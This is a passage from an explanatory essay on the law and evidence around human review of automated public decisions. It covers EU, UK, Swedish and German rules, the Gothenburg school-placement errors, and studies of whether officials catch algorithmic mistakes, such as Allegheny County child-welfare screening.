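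Having an officer review only the challenged refusals need not take more time either. If the officer spends three minutes on each of 200 letters, signing them takes ten hours a week. In the same ten hours, the officer could give 20 applicants half an hour each. Nobody would be looking at the other 180 cases, as before, and some of those applicants would have a good reason for an exception but not know that it counted. To find some of them, the council could have an officer read a random sample of unchallenged refusals. Whether officers who open the file catch the program's mistakes is a separate, empirical question.

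## What does the law ask of the human?

Suppose the woman refused by the housing program sues the town. Her lawyer would ask whether the officer's signature makes the refusal a human decision, whether the town had the power to leave the check to a program, and whether anyone had made sure the program worked. Different branches of law cover these questions, and a town can easily comply with one and break another.

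In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a place on a housing list would almost certainly qualify.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the GDPR itself requires that the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Public bodies mostly rely on the third exception, for which the regulation leaves the details to national law.

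Dutch law, for example, allows automated decisions that are necessary for a public task, but not if they are based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. The law allows a decision tree like the one for Utrecht's parking permits. It would not allow a program to refuse welfare because of a risk score, so Amsterdam could not have let Smart Check decide applications.

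### When a score is the decision

A decision still counts as "solely" automated if the officer who signed the town's letter never opened the file. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

It is harder to say who decides when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and the person asked SCHUFA what had gone into it. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made their own decisions. The court held that calculating the score is an automated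 decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling concerned a loan, but its reasoning does not depend on the lender being a private company. It could matter to a council that buys scores from a supplier or gets them from another agency. If the council's officers nearly always follow the score, the organisation that calculates it may unintentionally be making decisions about residents.

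Courts will still have to work out how much reliance is too much. If a housing officer departs from the program's result in 2 out of 200 cases, the officer may be following the program blindly, or the program may be right 99 per cent of the time. The other 198 files would be better evidence than the 2 departures, if they show whether the officer read them.

### The British rule and its gap

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026; not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*) explains that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The organisation must tell people about such a decision, let them respond to it and challenge it, and bring in a person if they ask for one.

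The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. For most personal data, an organisation no longer has to fit one of the old exceptions before it automates a significant decision, as long as it provides the required safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

Huq points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome. In the housing example, the applicant would have the rights in Article 22C because the officer never opened her file. If the officer had read it for five minutes and then agreed with the program, the applicant would lose those rights, although the program might have influenced the result just as much. She could probably still ask for a review under housing law, but not every council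 service offers one.

The rule makes sense if a careful reviewer protects the applicant better than a right to object does. But it gives a council a reason to add a reviewer to avoid the duties that come with full automation, and it is uncertain whether required reviewers are effective.

### A duty to ask about the tool

An English public law case about a council's schools may fill part of the gap. Tameside council, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools, which do not. After a local election in 1976, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The education secretary doubted it had enough time, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and used a statutory power over councils that act unreasonably to order it to carry out the old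 plan.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, sided with the council in a judgment reported in 1977. According to Huq, Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had considered the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

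Lawyers call this second requirement the Tameside duty to inquire, and it is fairly light. In a 2014 case over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that a public body mainly decides for itself what to investigate and how far. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. This is the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case. A later ruling added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information.

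Huq argues that the duty also applies when an official relies on AI. The official would then have to inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. A council that sends surveyors only to flats with a high damp score should have good evidence that the score is reliable for its own flats. If surveyors visit every flat and the score only sets the order of visits, the supplier's test report may be enough.

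Huq reports that Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* is a standard work, thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that *Wednesbury* is sufficient and wants courts to review a decision more closely where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can suffice, because a rational decision needs more information about a tool when more depends on the tool.

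The two views would produce different results if a council had read the supplier's brochure and asked nothing further. Under *Wednesbury*, a tenant would have to show that no reasonable council could have been satisfied with the brochure, which is difficult if many councils are satisfied with it. Craig's approach would let a judge ask more directly whether the council should have tested the tool. Huq is probably right that the existing law can stretch this far, but a claimant would find it hard to rely on that argument before a court has accepted it.

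English courts have already required something similar on a different legal basis. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken the public sector equality duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers looked at each match before acting on it, but the court did not accept that as a substitute for checking the software. Councils have the same duty.

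### Power that only people could hold

Other laws put the argument from authorisation into legal form by limiting whether a public body may hand a decision to a program at all. In a Swedish municipality, the elected council leaves most areas of work to committees of politicians, which delegate routine decisions. The Local Government Act listed whom a committee could delegate to, and the list included only people. SKR's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner* (2022), a circular from the national association of municipalities and regions, explains that municipalities therefore had no legal basis for automated decisions until 1 July 2022, when an amendment added "an automated decision function" to the list. State agencies had already been able to automate decisions for some years.

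The municipality of Sundsvall wanted to make its first automated decision on the day the law changed. In Sundsvalls kommun's *Snabbare och bättre service med automatiserade beslut* (2022), Marcus Matteby, its head of IT, describes the aim of a municipality that never closes. Sundsvalls kommun's *Automatiserade beslut för elevresor* (2022) applies the idea to pupils' travel to school.

The amendment left out decisions by the full council. According to SKR, the council mostly deals with political questions, which are poorly suited to automation. A municipal committee, however, can decide on its own to automate the decisions it is responsible for. Enström's motion for the conservative Moderate Party, *med anledning av prop. 2021/22:125 Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, proposed that the full council make that choice. A committee of Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, recommended rejecting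 the motion, and the law leaves the choice with the municipal committee. The municipal committee stays responsible for the program and must have staff and routines for cases the program cannot handle. It can also take a case back at any time before the decision.

Sweden also excludes some routine decisions from automation because of the GDPR. The government thought its Administrative Procedure Act provided the safeguards that Article 22 requires, such as the right to appeal and to have mistakes corrected, so a municipality may not automate a decision to which those safeguards do not fully apply. SKR gives the example of a resident's parking permit, because Swedish law allows no appeal against a decision on one. A Swedish town therefore could not copy Utrecht's decision tree, although almost nobody would say that a parking permit requires human judgement. The government chose this cautious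 reading because the EU court had not said whether an appeal is always necessary.

Even for the remaining decisions, SKR advises looking at what a case involves. Automation suits applications with clear criteria and facts supplied by the applicant. The need to assess where a person lives or how far away something is counts against automation. This advice would rule out, or at least cast doubt on, automating the residence check in the housing example. It also raises a question about Sundsvall, since a Swedish pupil's right to free transport depends partly on the length and safety of the route.

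German law looks at discretion instead. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague term fits the facts. (This is the federal act. Municipalities usually follow the equivalent act of their state, and most of these contain a similar rule.)

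Of the two Dutch parking rules, Amersfoort's could pass the German test because it says "is refused". Alkmaar's says "may" refuse, so the wording of section 35a would require a person to decide, even though the rule leaves an official almost no choice in practice. The test is easy to apply because it depends on the legal text. But a council that wanted to automate could replace "may" with "must", and residents with unusual circumstances would then lose any chance of an exception.

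Another provision of the same act reduces that risk by requiring an authority that uses automatic means to take into account relevant facts that the applicant reports and the automated procedure would otherwise miss. For social benefits, a separate German rule allows full automation unless something in the case calls for an official to handle it. Both provisions resemble Meehl's broken-leg exception, though they depend on somebody noticing the relevant fact.

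England has no comparable rule on automation. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another authority, and does not mention software. A council could argue that an officer who sets up and supervises a program makes the program's decisions, but the courts have not properly tested that argument. A council with discretion must also stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and a program with no field for special circumstances cannot take that information into account.

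### School places in Gothenburg

On 30 April 2020, Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, published its school placements for the autumn. Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation, found that her son had a place at a school the family had not chosen. His classmates were placed at eight different schools. Four children from the same block were assigned to four schools, and some pupils faced hour-long journeys to the other side of the river. Kronblad describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025). She writes as a parent who sued, but the city's own publications confirm much of her account.

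In 2020 the school authority used a new system to assign about 12,000 pupils at once. Administrators had previously allocated places using spreadsheets. Under the city's rules, distance meant the walking or cycling route, and case law supported this, but the system measured straight lines. Suppose one school is 1.5 kilometres away across a river, but 8 kilometres away by the nearest bridge, and another is 2 kilometres away on the child's own bank. The system would treat the school across the river as nearer. When a child was wrongly given a place across the river, a child who lived near that school had to go to another one.

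*Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020), a press release Göteborgs Stad issued three weeks later, contains an apology and preliminary figures. The share of pupils who got their first choice had fallen from 88 to 78 per cent. The share who got none of their choices had risen from 4 to 13 per cent, although parents could now list five schools instead of three. About 875 families had appealed and about 2,500 had asked to change schools.

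Counts of the children affected vary widely. Kronblad gives one figure in the book and another in an article for FEPS (2025), the Brussels foundation that published the book. A third appears in *Tech seminar* (2022), the Stockholm School of Economics' announcement of a talk she gave.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 | Pupils starting year 4 who got a new offer because their school was too far away | Göteborgs Stad |
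| 450 | Children placed beyond the city's distance limit, for whom it offered to put things right | Vinge and Fjaestad |
| About 700 | Children who spent all of lower secondary school at the wrong school | FEPS |
| Over 1,000 | Children whom lawfully coded software would not have placed where they went | Stockholm School of Economics |

The first two figures are the most reliable, because anyone with a map can check a distance. The last two depend on what the right placement would have been. Kronblad herself explains that each placement affects the others and that many different allocations could be lawful. A child could also get none of their chosen schools without any error, because those schools were full.

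The city's auditors reported in March 2021. They found serious failings and gave the politicians' school committee the graver of their two grades of criticism, though they still recommended approving its conduct for the year, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). Kronblad's chapter describes these failings. The school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software developers about straight-line distances. The system took too little account of parents' wishes and had the wrong addresses for some schools. Staff made only a few spot checks before sending out the decisions. The authority's own rules required staff to pass any decision against a parent's wishes to a supervisor, but they did not, so the person who formally made those decisions had never seen them.

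The authority did not look at the results because it worried that administrators might be tempted to change individual placements. The worry had some basis, since an outside review, summarised in Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), found that parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on case officers, although none of the placements it sampled was wrong as a result. But the authority could have let staff check the results for obvious errors without letting them change a child's placement on their own.

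Even with correct distances, the city's rule was doubtful. It gave priority at a full school to the pupil who lived nearest, but Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court had ruled in 2015 that living nearest is not enough by itself. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2020) explains that the committee changed the rule that October to favour the pupil who would otherwise have the longest journey. Suppose one child lives 1 kilometre from a popular school and 1.5 from the next, and another lives 2 kilometres from the first school and 6 from the next. The new rule gives the place to the second child, who would have lost it under the old one. Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021) reports that the next year 85 per cent of those who made a choice got their first choice and 95 per cent got one of their choices.

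### Who had to prove what

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. She wanted the administrative court to examine the code and declare the whole process unlawful, so that the city would have to reallocate every place. She did not ask for a different school for her son. She argued that the decisions were fully automated, which the law did not yet allow municipalities to do, and that the system used the wrong distances and neglected parents' wishes. She asked the city for the code in about 20 emails and never received it, so her evidence was an analysis of where children had been placed.

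The city replied that the system was only decision support and that people had made the decisions. It offered no evidence for this and was not required to. The court held that Kronblad had to disprove the city's account by showing that software had made the decisions. She could not do this without the code, and the court did not ask the city for it. The appeal court refused to hear the case. Kronblad then sent the auditors' report to the Supreme Administrative Court, which also refused, without giving reasons, so no court ever examined the algorithm.

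The person who challenges a decision normally has to show what is wrong with it. Otherwise a bare accusation could force a municipality to justify thousands of placements. But the rule works badly when only one side has the evidence, and Swedish law already allowed for that. In June 2024, when it quashed another Gothenburg school placement, the same court explained that the complainant must show illegality in the first instance, but that the burden can pass to the municipality, which must be able to account for the basis of its decision (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, 2024). The court cited a precedent from 2010.

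This later judgment does not prove that Kronblad would win today. It concerned one child whose older brother attended the school their mother wanted. The city's rules put siblings first, and its own explanation showed that it had put another group ahead of them, so the court could decide the case without seeing any code. Even then, the court could only cancel the placement and could not give the child a place.

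The judgment also casts doubt on the claim in Kronblad's chapter that municipalities may now let a system make the final decision on school places. The court held that the mother could challenge the placement only through legality review, a limited procedure in chapter 13 of the Local Government Act. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023), the official text in force since January 2024, forbids a committee to delegate decisions subject to that procedure to an automated function. If that ban covers ordinary school placements in Sweden, a person must still decide them, and a municipality that uses software must be able to show that a person made the decision.

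Kronblad wants the law to reverse the burden of proof in cases about algorithms and to let courts review the code as well as individual decisions. A narrower change would have been enough in Gothenburg. If the law had required the city to produce the code, the settings and a record of who approved the placements, the court could have found the error under the normal burden of proof.

### Was it just a municipal mistake?

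Kronblad retold the case in The Guardian in *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (2026). Tim Worstall replied in *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. He blames the council for failing to account for the river, but argues that any organisation can make a foolish mistake and that the real harm came from officials who would not admit or correct it. He sees outside correction as the remedy, and expects it from markets and competition rather than from bureaucracies.

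Worstall is right about the technology. Kronblad also says the system was not based on AI, did not learn from data and was easy to understand, and compares it to a white box wrapped in black paper. Neither thinks a cleverer algorithm was the answer. Competition is a less convincing remedy. Swedish parents can already choose publicly funded independent schools, and that choice did not get the misplaced children into schools near their homes.

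But software did make the mistake worse. An administrator who knew Gothenburg might have sent one child across the river, but would probably have hesitated before sending the hundredth. As with the misread travel rule in the Dutch student grant system, one error affected every case, and in Gothenburg nobody had to look at the results first. Parents could not see the pattern from their own child's letter, and the city could deny that the decisions were automated. All of this can happen without AI, which is a good reason to regulate automated decisions by their effects on people rather than by the technology behind them.

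### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's newest rule on human oversight, in the 2024 AI Act, depends on the technology. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act lists AI that assigns pupils to schools as high-risk, but Gothenburg's system would probably have fallen outside it. It is less clear whether the Act would cover an optimiser like Boston's. A system like Smart Check, which learned from past cases and helped to assess welfare applications, would very likely count as high-risk.

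Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

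The AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision, although two people must confirm a match in some uses of biometric identification. An office could comply with Article 14 by having staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, but Article 22 of the GDPR might still require a person to be involved in the individual case. Human oversight under Article 14 is mainly meant to catch errors and prevent harm, and the Act barely addresses whether the person overseeing the system has democratic authority to decide.

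These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and school places. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then do not have to comply until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. A welfare office that introduces a risk model in December 2026 therefore does not yet have a duty under Article 14 to make sure that its caseworkers can overrule the model.

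## Does a human check improve the decision?

Article 14, like most rules on oversight, rests on the idea that an official who can overrule a system will do so when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested this idea in laboratories, in surveys and, more rarely, in offices where officials decide real cases.

### What a reviewer has to do

In the housing example, the officer who signs the refusals sees nothing wrong, because the letter gives 14 months and the rule requires 60. To notice the mistake, the officer needs information that the program did not use, such as the applicant's earlier years in the town, and enough time to look for it. The officer also needs the authority to change the result, and a manager who does not treat every change as a delay. Even then, the officer has to work out which results to change, which is difficult when most of them are correct.

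Suppose a share e of the program's results are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong results and spoils a share s of the right ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the review reduces their number only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s.

The same reviewer can reduce mistakes when a program is often wrong and add to them when it is usually right. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of wrong results and wrongly changes 4 per cent of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 results are wrong, the reviewer corrects 180 and wrongly changes 28, so mistakes fall from 300 to 148. If only 50 are wrong, the reviewer corrects 30 and wrongly changes 38, so mistakes rise from 50 to 58. A more accurate program therefore needs a reviewer who is more selective about which results to change.

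Reviewers can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion leads them to ignore useful advice, often after they have seen the system make a mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where the facts can be established, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Municipal tools do both kinds of task, such as identifying damp flats, which a surveyor can check now, and predicting which tenants will fall behind with the rent next year, which nobody can yet know.

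### Forty-one policies

Green, who makes the most sweeping case against human checks, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely.

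Green first finds that the evidence does not support these policies. People often follow inaccurate advice and discount accurate advice. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they frequently do so to jail defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. The usual remedies are disappointing, since explaining a score can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

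The second finding is that an ineffective check can do harm by reassuring people about a tool that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores when sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. If a score never changes a sentence, it is useless, and if it does, its use needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

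Green's evidence is broad but uneven. Much of it comes from courts and from online experiments with lay people. Many of the studies measure success by the accuracy of the final prediction, although an official may depart from a score for a good reason unrelated to the prediction. Green also briefly mentions that child protection staff in one American county corrected many of a tool's errors.

### Advice from an algorithm or a consultant

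Most earlier studies of officials and risk scores compared people who had the computer's advice with people who had none, so they could not show whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, therefore compared advice from an algorithm with advice from human consultants in three experiments in the Netherlands. The case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good reputation, inspired the design.

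Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm, and others that it came from consultants. All read that the score was 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to rely on. In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others.

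The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed the teacher with the lowest one.

| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

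(The last two columns include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.)

People did not follow the algorithm significantly more than they followed the consultants in any of the experiments. The second experiment found some evidence of what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. A teacher with a low score was more likely to lose her job if she had a Moroccan surname. But this result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and not when the analysis excludes people who had not read the task properly. The difference was much larger among participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9 per cent against 6.2) than among those with the algorithm (11.6 against 10.6). This contrast could also be due to chance, but the experiment provides no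 evidence that algorithms make selective adherence worse.

The civil servants answered a few weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. They trusted the algorithm's advice less than the consultants' advice and were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, at least for a while. This explanation fits the finding that civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms did not trust one source significantly more than the other. But the civil servants belonged to a panel linked to the government, and some may just have wanted to appear fair.

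These results are less reassuring about human checks than they look. Participants saw the contrary evidence next to the score, and they made one decision rather than 200. A reviewer who defers equally to machines and consultants is also a poor check on either. A score that is right 95 per cent of the time should usually outweigh one short written assessment, so the nine in ten who went against it may have given it too little weight.

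### Reviewers with preferences of their own

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, gave reviewers a tool it knew was unfair. In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals' earnings depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

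About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that used neither attribute. The researchers told them which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, and their oversight did not stop the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. German and Italian professionals tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. An earlier account of the study by the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. Both accounts can be correct if the professionals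 gave both models little weight.

In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The experiment had rewarded this, since they earned more by picking a fast adder than by treating people equally. A council that judges its reviewers by the number of files they close creates a similar incentive. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual oversight to oversight of the whole system, including clear guidance on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that show reviewers their own possible biases. Such data would have been useful in Amsterdam, where nobody had measured the caseworkers' bias before the Smart Check trial.

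### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can catch a system's mistakes comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began showing a risk score from 1 to 20 to its child welfare call screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A model calculates the score from county records by estimating how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

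The fault caused some of the data to reach the model as zeros, so screeners saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations mostly supported their judgement. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

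Screeners were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all the reports the tool marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still look up the original records, which were correct, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. They doubt whether people hired later would do as well. The screeners' distrust of the tool may have helped too. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which the screeners received very little information about how the tool worked, thought it was unreliable, and made a game of trying to understand it.

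The study has limits. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. The "correct" scores came from the same model, so the study shows that screeners recovered what a working model would have shown them, but not that they improved on it. Some of the recalculated scores also reflect facts that emerged after the call, although De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to have had little effect.

### The argument over race

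A separate study of the same tool, published in 2022, found that call screeners reduced the racial disparities in its recommendations. County staff then recommended using different data and preparing them differently. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their whole analysis with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

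| | First analysis | With the county's new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: share of Black and white children it would have selected for investigation | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Screeners with the tool: share they selected | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of screeners with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main result held with the new data, where the racial gap is 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the screeners. The result on accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate. They also object to the measure because it scores screeners on outcomes that the tool was built to predict but the screeners were not trying to predict, and because an investigation can influence those outcomes.

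The county never let the tool decide alone, so the comparison depends on a hypothetical rule. Under that rule, the county would have investigated every child with a high score, or 58 per cent of all the children, which is more than the screeners chose to investigate. But even a stricter rule, limited to the 26 per cent of children in the mandatory category, would have produced a gap of 11.7 points. The researchers' choice of threshold therefore doesn't fully explain why the screeners' gap was smaller.

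Before they had the tool, screeners selected 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Once they had it, they kept the tool from widening this gap but hardly narrowed it. A smaller gap also does not prove that decisions improved, because it does not show which children were in danger.

### A trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured harm to children more directly. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see a risk score only for randomly selected families. The researchers matched the 4,681 children in the trial to statewide hospital records.

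Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small and barely statistically significant drop (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income appeared to halve, but these estimates are too uncertain to rely on, and Black children made up only about 4 per cent of the sample.

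The improvement probably came from the score and the teams using different information. The model relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and used nothing from the new report, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved teams some searching through old records and let them focus more on what had changed in the family.

The trial shows that a score can help social workers, but it is weaker evidence that they make better decisions than an algorithm would alone, because testing an algorithm that decided alone was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what such an algorithm would have done, and concluded that people with the tool would probably have outperformed the algorithm. Their study belongs to a research programme led partly by the tool's developer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

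### Why the task matters

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

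One of the studies they include shows both effects. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone correctly judged 55 per cent of the reviews and 81 per cent of the birds. With the AI's advice, they reached 69 per cent on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90 per cent on the birds, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. It made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers or stated how confident it was.

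The type of work also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they produced open-ended work such as a text, though that gain could be due to chance. An officer who rewrites an AI draft of a consultation summary may therefore add more than one who approves or rejects scores.

These experiments predate today's models, which outperform people at many more tasks. A reviewer who can overrule any decision is therefore more likely to worsen results than the averages suggest, at least where a council uses a recent model for a task with a right answer. But many councils use much simpler tools, and would have to test how their own staff compare with the tool.

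These findings help to explain why the other studies disagree. Child welfare staff in Allegheny and Colorado had information that the model lacked, and did the same work every day. Judges who set bail must forecast a stranger's behaviour, and they never find out how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were given the same facts as the model, so they had little to add except their own preferences.

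For some decisions, nobody can establish whether a human check helped. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased result would have been, which is often unclear in questions of fairness. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. The same difficulty applies to political decisions such as Boston's school hours, which have no correct answer to compare them against.

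### Testing the check before relying on it

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in a written report before using it in important decisions. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the case for an algorithm is weaker the more discretion the decision requires and the less trustworthy the tool is. If people are to oversee the tool, the report would also have to include evidence that they can. Green suggests gathering this evidence through experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and monitoring the oversight once the tool is in use.

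The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. At the local level, Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that since 2018 has required city departments to explain any surveillance technology in a public report and get the City Council's approval before using it.

This is a lot of work for a small municipality, even if the rule covers only important decisions. Towns that buy the same product could share the cost of the first experiments. Each town could then test its own reviewers cheaply by adding some results it knows to be wrong to the normal queue, much as airports show security staff X-ray images with fake weapons in them. If the town also has a second person recheck a sample of ordinary files, it can estimate c, the share of wrong results that reviewers correct, and s, the share of right results that they spoil.

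Counting how often reviewers overrule the system is easier than testing them with planted mistakes, but a council learns much less from it because a low rate is ambiguous. Green argues that if the rate is high, the agency should repair the tool or stop using it. A test with planted mistakes would also let a council compare ways of organising the review. Green considers one method promising, in which officers write down a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, so that they can compare the two.

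### Who takes the blame

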